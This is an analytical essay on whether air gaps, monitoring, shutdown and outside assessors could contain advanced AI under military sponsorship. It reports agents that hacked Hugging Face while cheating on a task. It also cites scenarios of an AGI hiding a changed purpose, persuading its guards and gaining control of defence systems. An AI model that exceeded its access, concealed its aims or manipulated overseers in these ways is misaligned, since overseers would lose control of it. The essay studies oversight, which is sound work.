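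The incident also doesn't show what an AI with hostile goals would do. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told the magazine that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated while carrying out its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended. The disagreement matters little for containment, because the damage to Hugging Face was the same either way. But agents trying to hide would probably have been quieter than these, which overloaded a service and set off several alarms.

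OpenAI has since removed the shared service from the research environment and is putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. It now requires AI systems to monitor the models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. It also paused one form of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

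These changes address the failures that occurred, including the human ones. It is harder to judge whether they would catch a different failure. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have given early warning of the break-in. That claim needs some caution, because the company used what it learned from investigating the break-in to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, and detecting an incident already studied is an easier test than detecting a new one.

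### Outside assessors inside the companies

A company that investigates itself chooses what to look at, so people have wanted outside assessors to check. How much those assessors can see and publish varies widely, even between assessments of the same company by the same assessor.

METR (2026) carried out one of the lighter evaluations before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR was unpaid and had ten business days of access to the model, and Anthropic gave it information that included scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For the October review of the misalignment argument, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

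Embedded assessors get considerably more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

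An assessor's right to publish is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with a high level of access, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is better than silence from the assessor but much weaker than seeing the evidence.

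A company can also limit what outside investigators examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the July incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May, the decision of 27 June or the slow shutdown afterwards. The investigation therefore covered what the agents did more thoroughly than what OpenAI's staff did about them.

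Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

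METR is more open to criticism for its limited authority than for its judgement. It has published conclusions unfavourable to the companies it assesses, including that Anthropic's argument was far from adequate. But these assessors work under agreements with the companies, and lack a bank supervisor's legal power to enforce instructions. They can warn the public that a safeguard is weak, provided the company discloses enough of the evidence. A classified project could allow them even less.

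## How command, secrecy and rivalry affect the safeguards

Assessors now working inside AI companies can publish some of what they find, but a defence sponsor would put its AGI project under military command and official secrecy. It would probably also be racing a foreign government. The sponsor could build a better air gap than most companies and guard the power switch more securely. But its officials would also have stronger reasons to bypass the air gap and keep the system running.

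### What a defence sponsor does well

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already run buildings that nobody enters without a clearance, and they are used to keeping guard and duty officer posts staffed for decades. They know how to order a shutdown and who must carry it out. An organisation that counts every warhead might also find it natural to count every copy of a model's weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points to another advantage of having only one project. Companies set their own thresholds for pausing, and competition undermines those thresholds. As of 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project could adopt one set of halt rules without fearing that a less cautious company would win, but the same fear would return if a foreign government ran its own project.

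In a clear chain of command, a superior can also order staff to relax a safeguard. An employee who disagrees with a company's decision can resign and tell a newspaper about it, but someone who did that after working on a classified project could go to prison.

### Gladstone AI's plan for a national project

Gladstone AI, a small American company that works on AI and national security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), one of the most detailed studies of what a government project would need. Harris and Harris, who founded the company, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, people who had run cyber operations for governments, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders, and researchers and executives from the leading AI companies.

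In November 2024, former special forces operators toured an AI data centre worth about $2 billion. One of them described an attack costing about $20,000 that would destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

Most of the study's interviewees are anonymous and the published version has many redacted passages, so outsiders can check little of it. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports the researchers' statement that an unredacted version circulated inside the Trump White House. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) credits the study with "extraordinary inside access", which is a good reason to trust its descriptions of particular sites. Its broader claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company deserves more caution because it rests largely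 on the judgement of unnamed former officials.

The warning about foreign components applies to physical shutdown as well as to the air gap, because a sponsor relying on shutdown would need to trust the equipment that controls the electricity. American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for many parts of their power and cooling systems, and operators told Harris and Harris that some parts have no other supplier. Harris and Harris fear that a national project built from such parts would contain hidden means of spying and sabotage from the start. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed machine. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

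In August 2026, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) warned that malicious code could spread through AI infrastructure while the systems appeared to work well.

Vetting is also a weaker advantage than it looks. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the ordinary process for a Top Secret clearance is slow and ignores useful information, some of it public. One expert on background checks said a person's criminal record in one county might be completely unknown after they moved across the country.

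The study treats security and control of the AI as a single problem. A former Israeli cyber operative said the worst outcome would be an American AI weapon with a hidden flaw, planted by China or Russia through the training data. The project's staff might then believe they had contained a loyal system when it served an adversary. Twelve current or former researchers at leading companies were also asked about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Their answers typically ranged from 10% to 80%, which mainly shows how little they agree.

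Harris and Harris still want containment. It could stop a model copying its weights out of the building, and if staff caught the model trying, they would have early warning that the danger was real. They also suggest an experiment in which testers use the project's own models to deceive chosen colleagues about something important. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone. But Harris and Harris think a real superintelligence with goals different from its makers' "probably won't be containable in the long run". Chalmers and the 2014 forum post reach much the same conclusion.

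A former senior intelligence executive suggested to Harris and Harris that the project appoint a kind of ombudsman for AI control, who would weigh the risks whenever the AI became more capable or the project proposed to loosen its containment. Harris and Harris want at least one full-time person in the role, with deep technical knowledge, some authority over the whole project and direct access to its leaders. They worry that the signs of losing control of the AI will be ambiguous, and that leaders in a race will settle for a superficial fix. They are right to worry, but an ombudsman who reports to those leaders is a weaker check than the board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which can refuse permission to continue.

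Harris and Harris compare the most serious decisions in an AI project to those in nuclear command. In some circumstances, the authority to launch nuclear weapons passes from the President to base commanders so that they can respond in time, with other checks on them. Harris and Harris suggest that an AI project should also work out which decisions a few people may take on the spot and which need someone more accountable to voters. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a nuclear operator decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while a person typing instructions to an AGI can ask for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to approve the instructions as well as the answers.

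### Using a contained system as a weapon

In a footnote about the ombudsman, Harris and Harris say that a project might choose to reduce containment so that its AI could support offensive cyber operations. They mention this in one sentence and do not recommend it. But the choice would follow naturally from the rest of their plan, in which the project exists to keep the United States ahead of China and quickly puts each useful new capability into offensive operations.

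If the AGI is to attack a foreign computer network itself, it needs a connection to that network, which removes the air gap. If the defenders respond within seconds, the AGI cannot wait for a reviewer to read each message. Once its programs are running on computers abroad, cutting the power at home may not stop everything it has started. A single order to use the system as a weapon could therefore weaken all three safeguards at once, and a shared cause like this makes a set of barriers much less reliable than it looks.

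Under Aschenbrenner's alternative, the isolated system would only design the weapon. People would inspect the resulting program, carry it out of the building and run it themselves. The air gap and the power switch would remain in place, but reviewers would find it extremely hard to decide whether a program designed to be dangerous was dangerous only to its intended target.

There would also be pressure to let information back in. The operators interviewed for the study insisted that nobody knows whether a capability works until somebody has used it against an adversary. If the first version of a weapon failed, its users would want to tell the AGI what had gone wrong and get a better one. The more the sponsor relied on the AGI in a conflict, the more material would cross the air gap and the less time anyone would have to read it.

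Harris and Harris want the project to build only the narrowest tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage until it is confident that it can control a broad superintelligence. That would reduce the conflict, because a specialised program is usually easier to test and less able to pursue ends of its own. It would not help much if the sponsor came to believe that a rival was about to finish an AGI and that narrow tools could not stop it.

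The most serious drawback of having a defence sponsor seems to be the conflict between isolating the system and using it. Companies also want to connect their models to the world, since customers pay for that, but they can usually postpone a product for a month without believing that the delay threatens the country's survival.

### Why a rival might attack the project

Rivalry could also threaten an isolated site from outside, because other states may have reason to sabotage it. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers a powerful state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might be able to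 dominate every other country. Either outcome would threaten the watching state's survival, so that state has a reason to act before the project succeeds.

Every state can follow this reasoning, so none can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. According to the paper, MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A state would start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, though the paper suggests that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

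*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would not wait quietly for American scientists to succeed in the Manhattan Project-style programme proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Satellites would easily spot a guarded compound in the American desert. From abroad, a remote, closed site looks the same whether its owners isolated it out of caution or to seize an advantage. An air gap may make matters worse in one respect, because it removes some of the milder ways of interfering from a distance, and a determined rival might then turn to harsher ones.

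An attack could also leave the AGI less contained than before. Harris and Harris point out that if a rival wrecks the project's secure data centre, the project must either fall behind or move its work to a less secure one. A sponsor in a hurry would be tempted to move. They add in a footnote, crediting Hendrycks with the idea, that this problem disappears if the two countries are only trying to stop each other. The project could then store the weights safely and wait, because it would not be losing a race.

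### Whether burying the site would help

A government worried about sabotage might put its computers deep underground and air-gap them. Missiles would have trouble reaching the site, and hackers would have no network connection to use. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the AI inside was still catching up with last year's commercial models or had begun to do original research. This would weaken deterrence by sabotage, which depends on a rival being able to attack and knowing when to do so.

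Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre, built to withstand attack, would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Much of that money would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest computer underground would be difficult, and if the project later needed ten times as many chips, it could hardly enlarge the site. Rivals could sabotage the work during construction or recruit someone inside. They could also threaten something else the sponsor values, which the bunker would not protect.

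Their answer about judging the site is weaker. They expect spies to learn much, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They would model these on the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. An AI inspector might eventually examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was building something forbidden, though they call this speculative. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972.

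A completely secret site is probably impossible. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide from foreign governments. Those governments could infer from the electricity supply that there is a large computer, but little about how capable its AI has become. Rivals who cannot tell may attack too late, or may attack a project that was no threat to them.

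In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, since a government knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, and that AI progress has no obvious equivalent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that enforcing limits on AI by force rests on the key assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress and step in early enough to prevent AI smarter than people. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), again stressing the need for the right stabilising measures.

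The defenders of MAIM have shown that a bunker would be slow and expensive to build and still open to pressure, but not that a rival could tell when the AI inside had become dangerous without being let in to inspect it. Inspections might strengthen containment, since they would bring in people who do not answer to the project's commander. But a sponsor that built the site to keep foreign governments out would be very reluctant to agree to them.

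### How rivalry changes the decision to stop

Rivalry makes people inside the project more reluctant to pause. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat. Some of its physicists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said the test should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, a limit more than 30,000 times lower than 10%.

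Reasonable officials could drift so far by applying the earlier rule for halting. In that example, a six-week pause lost about 1,000 units and was worthwhile once the probability of a 10,000-unit disaster passed 10%. Suppose the sponsor also believes that the pause would raise the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster. That adds 2,000 units to the loss from pausing and raises the threshold to 30%. If the extra loss builds up evenly over the six weeks, a one-hour pause is still worthwhile once the probability of disaster passes about 0.03%. Rivalry therefore mainly discourages the long halts that a project would need if it discovered a serious problem.

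These numbers depend on what the sponsor believes about its rival, and those beliefs may be wrong. For much of the late 1950s, the United States worried about a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Harris and Harris recommend much better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because it might let American leaders choose not to build a superintelligence if they doubted they could control it.

They also argue that a long lead would leave more time to work on control. This is plausible, since a project two years ahead could pause for longer without losing its lead than one two months ahead. But according to the MAIM argument, trying to gain such a lead provokes sabotage. A lead would allow time for caution only if rivals tolerated it, and they would have more reason to do so if they could verify that the leader was using the time that way.

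### Who could report a danger

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. A classified project could still appoint independent reviewers, but they would need clearances and could not publish freely. The sponsor might revoke the access of any reviewer it found troublesome. Much of the checking would then fall to the project's own staff, many of whom would work for contractors.

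The legal position of those contractors is uncertain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* traces their main protection to a pilot scheme in the 2013 defence policy law, which Congress made permanent in 2016. That protection covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who finds a disconnected alarm could probably meet that test, but a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that the AGI is hiding its abilities might not, because the danger is hard to prove and experts disagree about it. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

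Several agencies also have dissent channels that let staff object to a policy internally, though some exclude contractors. The government's Office of Special Counsel has described legal whistleblower protection for people who use these channels as "untested". Fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using them, and retaliation has occasionally happened even where the rules forbid it.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the best model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical objection. Ideally the panel members have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can appeal the decision. This is much better than a channel that only passes on complaints, because someone has to settle the question.

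Private AI companies can be secretive too. Former staff told Harris and Harris that some try to stop researchers from talking to the government and use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Their study recommends that a national project's overseers speak directly and constantly to its technical staff, who would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. If a defence sponsor did this, its leaders might learn of dangers sooner than officials do now, though the public would still learn very little.

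Congress could hold closed hearings, but its members would depend on the project for most of their facts. Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives, yet several of their recommendations would make that harder. They favour funding that does not expire each year, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the work, and acknowledge that Congress would give up some power by granting it. They also expect private investors to pay for much of the work. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris would limit lawsuits against the project to speed up construction, and they like remote sites partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal secrets.

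Each of these measures has a sensible purpose, but together they would remove many of the chances for legislators, judges or reporters to discover that somebody had relaxed a safeguard.

### Whether military thinking can cope with AGI

Some military writers doubt that any of these safeguards would work. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University Press journal, argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. Zweibelson contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which do only what their makers designed them to do. An AGI might change its own purpose and hide the change from the officers in charge, who would not know that it had stopped following their orders.

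Zweibelson describes a "phantasmal war" in which an AGI would attack a society's shared sense of what is real, perhaps so subtly that people never realised they were fighting. He also proposes "techno-eschatology", a philosophy of war suited to a final conflict, after which people either live under a completely new order or no longer exist. It adapts a category that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport used for religious and political movements that expect one last decisive battle.

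Zweibelson rightly points out that military command assumes a weapon has no aims of its own. An AGI project that treated the machine as ordinary equipment would watch the enemy more carefully than the machine. Zweibelson also warns that a clever AGI may persuade its guards to help it, which is consistent with the experiments on how well AI persuades people.

The conclusion goes much further than the evidence, which consists largely of scenarios and analogies. The article is really about superintelligence, so it says little about the less capable systems that containment is mainly meant for. It dismisses cutting a rogue system's power as wishful thinking, but does not explain why this would fail if the system's only copy were in one guarded building.

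Zweibelson also recommends quite conventional measures, including secrecy, sanctions, export controls on chips and keeping critical infrastructure on American soil. These are meant to hold back rival governments, so recommending them does not strictly contradict the claim that nobody can hold back the AGI. But it suggests that such measures still matter against human threats, including theft of the weights.

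The article opens with a story that illustrates the danger of rivalry better than it supports the claim that containment is impossible. In 2030 an American AGI begs the country's leaders for access to all their defence systems, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese AGI from destroying them. It soon has complete control, and the Chinese system responds within 12 hours. The American AGI asks for access and is never described as breaking through a barrier. Leaders would find such a request easy to refuse in peacetime, but much harder if they believed the other side had already granted a similar one.
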